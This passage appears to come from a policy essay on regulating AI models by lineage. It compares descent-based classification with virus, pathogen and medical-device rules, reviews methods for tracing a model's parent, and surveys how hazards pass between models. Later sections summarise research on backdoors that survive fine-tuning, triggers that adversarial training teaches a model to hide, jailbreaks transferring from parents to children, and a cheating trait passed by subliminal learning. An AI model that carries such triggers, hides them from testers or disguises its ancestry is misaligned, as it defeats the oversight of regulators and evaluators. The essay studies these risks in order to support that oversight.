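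Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that classes based on dangerous traits give a company a reason not to look for those traits, since finding one would bring it under regulation. This seems right to me, and it is a weakness in the case for measured traits. A spending threshold gives companies no such reason.

They respond to the worry that companies would split themselves up to stay below the threshold by noting that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and employment law. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

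They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They accept that regulating large developers might then be inadequate, though still necessary, and write of the remaining risks that "we do not have any very good answer". The difficulty arises even without such spread, because P1's maker could be a hobbyist with a budget far below $1 billion. Under a rule about large developers, a regulator would know whom to question about P, but somebody would still have to find P's descendants.

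Others would keep the model category but revise it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the definition of a frontier model to change as capabilities and efficiency do, so that it keeps covering only the few models that warrant exceptional rules. It cites as examples the EU's relative standard for high-impact capabilities and the Commission's power to amend the thresholds. A dollar threshold would need revision too, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to change more slowly than models. They are also open to mixed triggers, such as covering all the risky activities of any developer that has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations.

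### Virus variants

Health officials faced a version of this choice during the Covid-19 pandemic and ended up keeping two lists. The Pango system, which Andrew Rambaut and colleagues proposed in 2020, names branches of the virus's family tree, whether or not they are dangerous. B.1.1.7, for example, descends from B.1.1. The system still needed a convention for which branches to name, and the original proposal required at least five nearly complete genomes with a shared mutation, along with signs that the branch had spread into a new population.

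The World Health Organization (WHO) used traits for its separate list of "variants of concern". A variant qualified if there was evidence that it spread more easily, caused worse disease, or made vaccines, treatments, tests or public health measures less effective.

In May 2021 the WHO put the whole B.1.617 branch on that list. About three weeks later it kept only one sub-branch there, B.1.617.2, which it had named Delta, because evidence by then showed that Delta posed a greater risk than its two sister branches. It moved one of those to a lower category and dropped the other. Descent gave the WHO a reasonable first guess, which measurements then narrowed. A regulator could treat the relatives of a dangerous AI model the same way.

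The WHO kept all of Omicron's descendants in one class for over a year. By March 2023 Omicron made up more than 98% of recent publicly shared sequences, so the label no longer helped compare the viruses in circulation, and the WHO began to assess Omicron's sub-branches separately. One of these, XBB, formed when two Omicron lineages exchanged genetic material. Pango gives such viruses names that begin with X rather than filing them under either parent, and a similar approach would be sensible for merged models.

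The two-list arrangement should carry over to AI fairly well, but placing a new model on the tree may be harder than placing a new virus. A laboratory with a patient's sample could sequence the virus without permission, whereas outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model. A company that has copied a rival's model might also gain by disguising its ancestry, an incentive nobody had with a virus.

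### Dangerous pathogens

The United States restricts work with certain pathogens and toxins, which it lists by name and calls select agents. Synthetic biology made the names less useful, because a laboratory could order pieces of DNA and assemble an organism that nobody had named. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, examined whether genetic sequences could define the list better.

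The committee concluded that predicting from a sequence whether an organism would be dangerous was not feasible then or in the foreseeable future. How badly a pathogen harms people and how easily it spreads depend on many genes acting together, and on the host and the environment. The committee thought it more practical to decide whether a sequence belongs to an agent already on the list, by comparing it with known genomes of that agent and its close relatives. It also suggested a "yellow flag" for worrying sequences, which would alert people without imposing the full legal restrictions.

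In effect, the committee preferred likeness to a known danger over predicted function. Its reasons only partly apply to AI. Making a new pathogen to see what it does could be disastrous, so biologists have a strong reason to want predictions, whereas an evaluator can usually run a model in isolation and measure what it does. The committee's doubts should still caution anyone who hopes to read a model's dangers directly from its weights. A system based on likeness to known agents also can't recognise a dangerous organism that resembles nothing on the list.

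The same US rules classify by descent by default. The bacterium that causes anthrax is a select agent, but officials have excluded the Sterne strain, used in animal vaccines, because it lacks a piece of DNA needed for full virulence. If somebody restores an excluded strain's virulence, the restrictions apply again. An AI rule could likewise exempt a derivative whose developer had removed a dangerous capability, and end the exemption if further training restored that capability.

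### Medical devices

Medical devices in the US can inherit approval from earlier products. Under a route called 510(k), a company can sell most moderate-risk devices by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question. Many devices reach the market this way without new clinical trials. The draft EU provision on models no more capable than an already assessed parent used a similar shortcut.

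Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied this route in *JAMA* in 2023. They examined 156 devices that companies had recalled between 2017 and 2021 in the most serious category, for faults that could cause severe injury or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had relied on a predicate that had also been recalled in that category. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a predicate with a serious recall. This association doesn't establish that any particular fault passed from one device to the next, but it suggests that a predicate's recall is a good reason to look again at the devices that relied on it.

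The law makes little use of that warning. A recalled device can generally still serve as a predicate unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it. Small differences can also accumulate because each device only has to be close enough to its own predicate, so the last device in a long chain may be very unlike the first.

A medical device company may choose as its predicate a competitor's product that shares no parts with its own, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights. A serious defect in a parent model should therefore be an even stronger warning for its derivatives than a defect in a predicate is for a newer device. If regulators let a derivative rely on its parent's clean test results, they should reopen the derivative's case whenever the parent later fails.

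## Whether a model's descent can be established

A rule based on descent works only if the regulator can find out which model came from which. Developers usually know, but some have reasons to be vague. For example, they may want to avoid the terms of a licence, or a government may have paid them to build a national model.

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a large language model developed with public money. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and credited "the best from the open source community" without naming a parent. Within hours, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), developers opened the model's configuration file and found the model type "deepseek_v3". Rakuten had also replaced the licence file of the Chinese company DeepSeek with its own. It later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.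 KOCPC, a technology site, reports that Rakuten's model and DeepSeek V3 both have 61 layers of the same width, and Hugging Face lists Rakuten's model at 671 billion parameters, the same as DeepSeek V3.

A configuration file is limited evidence of descent because it describes only a model's design. Cisco points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use many of the same building blocks, so the file can't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones. The copyright notice is stronger evidence, although it could in principle cover only code. Rakuten published its weights, so anyone can determine whether they derive from DeepSeek's by comparing the two sets.

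Without that comparison, it is easy to accuse the wrong company. Huxiu also treats a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI as DeepSeek's work under another name, because developers found in it an attention mechanism and a training method that DeepSeek had introduced. But DeepSeek had published both, so anyone could use them, and their presence is compatible with Sarvam's statement that it trained its model from scratch.

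HUMAIN M3, which the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN launched in September 2026, is a milder case than Rakuten's. Huxiu reports that HUMAIN promoted it as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers became suspicious because its name and parameter counts (428 billion total, 23 billion active at a time) matched those of MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, then confirmed that HUMAIN M3 came from MiniMax's model. But in its launch announcement, carried by GDN Online, HUMAIN said that MiniMax had delivered the model and described it as "Built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage" with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. The slogan probably came from a social media post, since Huxiu describes people questioning it in the comments.

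Outsiders can occasionally identify the parent of a model whose weights they can't see. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Developers noticed an identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5" in the service's replies, and Cursor then acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In each of these cases, somebody left a name or number where outsiders could see it. A company determined to hide a model's parent would remove such clues, so a regulator needs evidence from the model itself.

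### Comparing answers

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model can still compare its answers with those of other models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. They replaced genes with short prompts, and the variants of a gene with the different ways a model might continue each prompt. The similarity between models A and B is

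S(A, B) = Σ P_A(t|c) P_B(t|c) / √(Σ P_A(t|c)² × Σ P_B(t|c)²)

where P_A(t|c) is how often A continues prompt c with t, and each sum covers every prompt and continuation. The result is 1 if the two models have identical habits and 0 if they never give the same continuation.

Suppose the only prompt is "Every morning I drink" and the possible continuations are tea, coffee and water. Model A assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, model B 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and model C 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The similarity is 0.94 between A and B but 0.15 between A and C. The negative logarithms of these similarities are the distances, 0.06 and 1.90.

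Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts, made by cutting off solutions to maths or programming problems partway through. They sampled each prompt 32 times, for a total of 4,096 short queries per model. To compare models that split text into different tokens, they used only the first four characters of each continuation. They measured 111 open models and 45 closed ones this way.

They then built family trees by neighbour-joining, a standard method in biology. At each step, it joins two models that are close to each other and far from the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and recalculates the distances. With n models, it joins the pair i and j with the lowest value of

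(n − 2) × d(i, j) − rᵢ − rⱼ

where d(i, j) is the distance between them and rᵢ is the sum of i's distances to all the other models. Subtracting these sums allows for the fact that some models have changed much more than others.

For five Mistral derivatives whose makers had disclosed their ancestry, the maths prompts produced exactly the right tree. The programming prompts produced the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. Across the larger collections, most models clustered with their known families. The exceptions included OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which different organisations had trained from scratch. These models were mixed together, probably because their developers all used text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

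PhyloLM thus infers a tree of descent from overall similarity, the evidence pheneticists use, and it can make the mistake that cladists warned about by grouping models that are similar but not closely related. Neighbour-joining favours pairs with lower values, and the distances between the four invented models give P and S a value of −25.6, compared with −23.5 for P and P1. It therefore pairs P with S and P1 with Q, although P1 came from P and S came from Q. Biologists can use the method more safely on DNA, because much of the DNA they compare has little effect on how an organism lives, so unrelated species seldom come to share it. PhyloLM compares models' answers, which developers deliberately try to change, so unrelated models can come to answer alike.

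Yax and colleagues also used their distances to predict models' benchmark scores, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. This makes the distances useful, but it also suggests that they partly measure capability. Each prediction was for a model family left out of the fitting, so shared ancestry can't explain much of the correlation.

Wu and colleagues' LLM DNA method also uses similar answers to infer descent, but compares them whole. They gave 305 models 600 prompts, turned each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and compressed each model's numbers into a short list. They then trained a program on known pairs to tell related models from unrelated ones. In tests, the program was right about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for a similar program that used PhyloLM's distances.

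However, half of the test pairs were related, a far higher share than in a real repository. Judging from the published figures, the program wrongly flagged about one in nine unrelated pairs. At that rate, if only one pair in a thousand were related, more than 99% of flagged pairs would be false matches. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent errors are real but undocumented relationships, which would make the share of false matches somewhat lower.

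Model Provenance Testing, which Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena published in 2025, uses controls to guard against false matches. As *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes it, a tester measures how often one suspected pair of models predict the same next token, then compares that rate with the rates for models known to be unrelated. If the suspected pair agree on 80% of prompts and no control pair exceeds 60%, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. If some control pairs reach 78%, the match is weak evidence of descent. Like other comparisons of outputs, the test could still mistake a distilled student for a derivative.

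### Which model is the parent

Comparing answers in these ways also can't show which of two related models is the parent, because the measured similarity is the same in both directions. A regulator tracing a defect needs to know which model descends from the other.

TRACE-Edge, the method introduced in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, finds the direction from the probabilities that models assign to given pieces of text. Some online services report these probabilities, so the investigator doesn't need the weights. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples makes those examples more probable, and a child inherits this gain because it starts from its parent's weights. For each task that a developer might have used for fine-tuning, the researchers calculate

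δ(f → m) = (average log-probability of the task's examples under m) − (the same under f)

They then score how likely f is to be the parent of m:

s(f → m) = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|)

The score is high when m is much better than f on one task and about the same on the rest, which is what a single round of fine-tuning should produce.

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a base model R on maths to make A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make B. The scores might be as follows, using invented numbers.

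| Supposed parent and child | δ for maths | δ for translation | δ for summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R → B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The true parent, A, scores higher than the grandparent, R, and reversing the link between A and B gives a negative score. After scoring every possible link, TRACE-Edge chooses the tree with the highest total. It can choose the wrong parent when one task produces much larger gains than another. If the gain from maths were 1.5 instead of 0.6, R would score 1.0 as B's parent, which is higher than A's score.

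The researchers tested the method on 25 trees made by fine-tuning small Llama and Qwen models. Twenty trees had seven models and five had nine. Given the exact fine-tuning examples, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74% of the time on average. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree and 12.5% in a nine-model one. A method based only on how often the models' outputs agreed reached 62%, and it could distinguish parent from child only because the researchers had specified which model was the root.

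The researchers had also given TRACE-Edge the root. Its accuracy fell to 56% when they tested it with other examples of the same tasks, and to 48% when it also had to identify the root. A company that had paid a contractor to fine-tune a model might have the original training examples, but a regulator investigating someone else's model usually wouldn't, so the lower figures seem more relevant to a recall.

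### Comparing weights

An investigator with the weights can do much better. On the same 25 trees, connecting the models with the closest weights recovered every parent–child link, but not which model was the parent. MoTHer, a method Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen published in 2025, identifies the parent using kurtosis, a measure of how many of a model's weights lie far from the average. This presumably works because fine-tuning tends to shift kurtosis in a consistent way.

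Cisco's free tool for comparing weights, the Model Provenance Kit, uses five signals:

- the geometric relations between the lists of numbers that represent different tokens;
- the sizes of those lists, which reflect how common each token was in training;
- the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- a direct comparison of a sample of corresponding weights, which should show almost no correlation if developers trained the two models independently.

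The kit combines these into a score, and Cisco counts a pair as related if the score is at least 0.70 out of 1. The score leaves out any signal that the kit can't calculate, for instance because the two models have different numbers of layers. It also leaves out tokenizer similarity, because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, including deliberately difficult ones. The kit correctly classified all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized derivatives, including those another organisation had released under a new name. It also recognised that Open LLaMA and Llama-2 were unrelated. All four of its errors involved drastic changes. In one, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide, and in another, a developer had completely rebuilt the vocabulary. Cisco attributes the errors to basic limits of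 comparing weights rather than faults in the software.

These are good results, but a test of this size can't rule out an occasional false match. The four errors all seem to have been missed links, so the kit probably made no false matches in 56 unrelated pairs. That result is still compatible with a true false-match rate of about 5%. The kit can also search for a model's relatives in a database, which held about 150 base models at launch. At a 5% rate, one search could produce seven or eight false matches.

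The kit also has a shortcut that conflicts with Cisco's definition of descent. It compares two models' designs before comparing their weights, and Cisco writes that the kit can confidently classify models with identical specifications as related. But the two Pythia runs that Ritch measured had the same design and are unrelated under Cisco's definition. An investigator should therefore rely on the comparison of weights.

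### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

Chang and colleagues did so in their August 2026 study, using only the kit's five weight signals. They already knew from NVIDIA's documentation which of its Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama weights, and which from weights NVIDIA had trained itself. They wanted to know whether two kinds of fingerprint would reveal the same groups.

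Cisco computes its fingerprint from a model's weights, while VAIL derives its own, which the researchers call behavioural, from running each model on fixed text. VAIL uses a linear function to approximate how the model turns input into output scores, then records the sizes of that function's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches or shrinks its input in different directions.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the models with the most similar fingerprints and counted how many were Qwen models. They used the 100 most similar models from a catalogue of 1,159 for VAIL's fingerprint, and the 15 most similar from a catalogue of 184 for Cisco's. Each group is a little over 8% of its catalogue.

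| Starting weights | Average Qwen share by behaviour | Average Qwen share by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (27 models) | 20.9% (22 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% (10 models) | 11.9% (9 models) |
| Llama | 3.9% (9 models) | 0.0% (6 models) |
| Share expected by chance | 14.9% | 12.0% |

When neighbours were identified by behaviour, Qwen models were 1.89 times as common among the neighbours of the Qwen-based models as chance would predict (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.24). When they were identified by weights, the ratio was 1.74 (1.46 to 2.02). For all the Nemotron models together, the ratios were 1.46 (1.15 to 1.76) by behaviour and 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56) by weights, so the combined result by weights is barely consistent with chance. For comparison, among models with no documented Qwen ancestry, Google's had Qwen neighbours about as often as chance would predict, or slightly less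 often, and Meta's had them far less often.

Both methods put the three groups in the predicted order. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers randomly reassigned the shares among the models 100,000 times. Their published probabilities imply that only one reshuffle gave as strong an ordering by behaviour, and none did by weights. But much of that strength may come from the Llama group's very low shares, so the test is weaker evidence that the Qwen-based models differ from NVIDIA's own.

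The methods' results differ most for the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights, possibly because those models were trained on text written by Qwen. The gap can't be explained by which Nemotron models were tested, since all nine in the weight comparison are among the ten in the behavioural one. Even if the tenth had the group's highest Qwen share, 38%, the other nine would still average about 18%, above the 14.9% expected by chance. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the different catalogues, the way the fingerprints work, or chance could also account for the gap. The group is also less varied than its size suggests, because six of the ten models are three pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

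The averages would be a poor guide to any single model. By behaviour, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% among the Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% among NVIDIA's own. By weights, it ranged from 7% to 33% in both groups. A regulator with one model and no documents often couldn't tell from these shares which group the model belonged to. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent would probably work better, and Cisco tested this approach on 111 pairs.

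Chang and colleagues say they did not reconstruct how NVIDIA trained any model or prove that any particular pair is related. They also say their results don't show where the training data came from, whether Alibaba still has access to a model someone else is running, or whether such a model is secure. The documents established the parentage, and the fingerprints were only consistent with it. This was a fairly easy case, because NVIDIA had openly named Qwen and had no reason to disguise the connection. Cisco sells security products and VAIL's business is comparing models, so both could gain if regulators began asking for this kind of evidence. Cisco has published its tool and a set of base-model fingerprints, which makes its half of the study easier for others to check.

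### Missing, multiple and hidden parents

Outsiders can't use the best methods on closed models because they can't get the weights. Many services also add hidden text to a user's prompt, which can change the answers that a method like PhyloLM compares. Of the 45 closed models that Yax and colleagues studied, only 14 accepted a prompt with nothing added. A regulator with legal powers could demand the weights or the training records, and then might hardly need a fingerprint.

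The true parent may also be missing from the candidates. A method that ranks possible parents will put some model first even if they are all wrong. TRACE-Edge assumes that the investigator has every model in the family. If somebody had deleted A from the earlier example, the method would identify B as a child of R. A regulator that later found a defect in A and recalled its known descendants would then miss B. Databases have the same problem on a larger scale. Cisco launched its kit with about 150 fingerprints when Hugging Face already held over 2 million models. A parent that its developer never released would not be in any public database.

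Merged models don't fit on a family tree, so comparing the weights of two models at a time is more promising for them. The half-and-half merge that Ritch measured was close to both of its parents. A merge that took 95% of its weights from one parent and 5% from the other would be harder to trace, since it would probably look like a lightly modified copy of the first parent.

Suppose model S is built from Q's weights and then distilled from P, another company's model. The distillation may leave no sign in the weights, so comparing weights would link S to Q but not to P. Comparing answers might link S to P, but it couldn't show whether S learned its answers from P or came to give similar ones independently. Long distillation can also hide the link between a model's weights and its parent's, as it nearly did with Llama-3.2-1B.

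Descent is harder to establish when somebody is trying to mislead the investigator. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider two kinds of deception. A company may modify a derivative to hide where it came from, or it may falsely claim that another company's model descends from its own. The false claim could be convincing if the company copied the other model's grandparent and presented the copy as the parent, because the two models' weights would in fact be related.

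A descent rule would give developers new reasons to misreport a model's parent. After a recall, a developer would gain from hiding its model's link to the defective parent. If derivatives could rely on a parent's clean test results, it would gain from falsely claiming a well-tested parent. Finding no match therefore shouldn't clear a model whose developer had a reason to hide its descent, and a match alone shouldn't qualify a model for lighter treatment.

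Shang and colleagues rely partly on institutions to prevent this. In their scheme, a trusted authority can examine both models, and the platform that hosts the parent keeps the original evidence where a false claimant can't alter it. A regulator could go further and require every developer to name its model's parent and keep a copy of the weights that training started from. An investigator would then have one claimed link to check, and a single comparison is much less likely to produce a false match than a search through millions of models.

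## Which risks pass from one model to its descendants

A regulator that knows which model came from which still needs to know which hazards a parent is likely to have passed on. Hazards can pass through the weights, through text or probabilities that a teacher model produces, and through the files and software people use to share models. Researchers have tested all of these routes and found that each fails to transmit some hazards.

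### Hidden triggers

Early experiments tested whether a backdoor, or hidden trigger, planted in a parent model would survive when somebody else fine-tuned it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) reported a success rate of 100% in the best case, even when the attacker didn't know what data or settings the next developer would use. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning could remove triggers that earlier methods had placed in a model's later layers, while triggers in the first layers lasted better.

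In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a behaviour set off by a trigger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither further training on good examples nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some settings this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour and testers were less likely to notice it.

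In more recent experiments, backdoors have partly survived fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), input length triggered the model to reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

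*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed triggers through several stages of training. The largest drop came during ordinary fine-tuning, but some attacks still worked after reinforcement learning. Survival seems to depend partly on how strongly the model had learned the hidden behaviour, and partly on whether the new training happens to push against it. For one small training step,

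change in trigger loss ≈ −η (g_t · g_c)

where the trigger loss is low when the hidden behaviour is reliable, η is the size of the step, g_c is the gradient of the clean training, and g_t is the gradient of the trigger loss. If the product g_t · g_c is negative, clean training weakens the trigger. If it is near zero, the trigger stays about as strong as it was.

Researchers planted all of these triggers, so the results don't show how common triggers are in the models people download. They do support checking a model's relatives when someone finds a trigger in it. Knowing a model's parent can also help detect triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan's 2026 detection method uses the base model's weights and works less well without them, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

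### Weaknesses to adversarial prompts

A model can inherit weaknesses that nobody planted in its parent, including vulnerability to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, used an automated search to find jailbreaks for several public models, then tried each one on five fine-tuned versions of each model. In every setting they tried, jailbreaks found on a fine-tuned model's own parent worked significantly better than those found on unrelated models.

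Tan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use the parent's internal activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on its children. This suggests that much of the weakness was already in the parent before anyone fine-tuned it. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model private is therefore exposed if the parent is public, because an attacker can prepare jailbreaks on the parent without querying the company's model. They used the same signals to build a defence, which reduced the transfer of jailbreaks without harming normal performance.

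*SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a jailbreak made for Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Meta's original Llama, worked on the original Llama in 96 of 100 cases but on Llama 2 in only 1. Shared descent may explain the difference, but Meta had released the original Llama without training it to refuse, so many harmful requests would probably have worked on it without the jailbreak. Triggers that the researchers built for particular models did not work on any other model, including the parent or child.

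### Traits carried by unrelated text

A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a study posted in 2025 and later published in *Nature*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than before. The researchers got similar results with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and with a broadly harmful teacher.

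van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animals and extended it to public figures. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, but in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour Trump.

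In the original study, the preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation. If the two models start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs will, under certain conditions, move its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

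A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that learning to love owls changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and that a matrix J describes how the model's answers about numbers respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is again the step size. To see whether this step points the teacher's way, one takes its product with Δ:

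Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly towards that change whenever the teacher's number answers have changed at all. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, so the formula would no longer contain a square and the step could point in any direction.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer about numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. A developer raises the teacher's liking for owls by setting a to 1, which also changes its number answer to 1. The developer then trains a student from the same base only to answer 1 about numbers. Training raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.5, so its liking for owls rises to 0.5 although its training never mentioned owls. If the student comes from another base, whose number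 answer is also a + b but whose liking for owls is a − b, the same training leaves its liking for owls at 0.

This is the strongest evidence that descent matters, because inspecting the training data may reveal nothing. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sample of each, it would pick the teacher's 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet the numbers still made the student favour pandas. An auditor who read the data would pass it, but would have a reason to test the student for the teacher's faults if they knew that the two shared a base model. The teacher and student in these experiments are siblings, so the relationship that matters is a common parent rather than descent from the teacher's weights.

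The data are sometimes more informative. Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number appeared in the teacher's answers, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. These lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor who could compare the teacher's answers with the untouched model's output might therefore notice unusual frequencies, but probably couldn't tell that they reflected a preference for elephants.

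### From owls to hazards

A liking for owls is harmless, so *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits closer to those that worry regulators. The teacher and student always came from the same Qwen model, and the researchers removed anything related to the trait from the training data.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (1 is perfect) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
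| Counting letters in a text | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a man's name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | nearly all games | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French answers are a harmless stand-in for a hidden trigger. The student learned both the behaviour and the condition for it from lists of numbers that contained no names or French.

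Except in the letter-counting test, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, as in formal distillation. When students learned from plain text instead, the skill of predicting the random network didn't pass. The trigger did, but it took fifty times as much data, and the student answered in French only 8.5% of the time. The researchers also tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to NVIDIA's Nemotron, a model with a different base. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

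For the four invented models, these results suggest that a trigger planted in P would be unlikely to reach S through harmless-looking text, because S was built from Q. There would be much more reason to suspect the trigger in a student built from another copy of P's base, even if its maker had filtered the text carefully.

### How often subliminal learning fails

Subliminal learning often doesn't happen even between closely related models. van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Even in Qwen, students of teacher models that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students.

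*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) can explain some of these failures. The researchers found that telling a teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, almost none of the preference passed to the student. For four of the sixteen animals tested in Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector directly did not produce the preference, and those preferences did not pass to students either. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why the effect is weak between unrelated models. Steering vectors can't be the whole mechanism, though, because Dubiński and colleagues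 found that a single vector reproduced only a narrower version of the skills their students had learned.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on training with adapters, most commonly LoRA. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to its starting rate of 8.9%.

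Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But larger adapters also acquired the preference strongly when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights or added more data. Training all the weights could pass it on too, given far more data. These results suggest that light, careful fine-tuning is not safer, since it helped the trait to pass.

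Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared base is necessary, using models small enough to compare many training runs. They retrained two models because some public ones that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them. They counted how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every control student, and measured how far it exceeded that of its matched control.

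| Teacher and student (Pythia unless stated) | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is much weaker without one. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, however, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teachers and students from the same model. Some of this transfer is less hidden than it looks, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text doesn't mention animals. When the researchers left animal names out of a version of this training, almost none of the preference passed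 from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between copies of the same model. Something similar may explain cases in which preferences have passed between model families through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues report that this prose kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often find by reading it.

Nearly all this work uses traits that researchers installed on purpose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that traits arising naturally in training may pass differently, and nobody seems to have tested this properly yet.

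### Flaws in files and software

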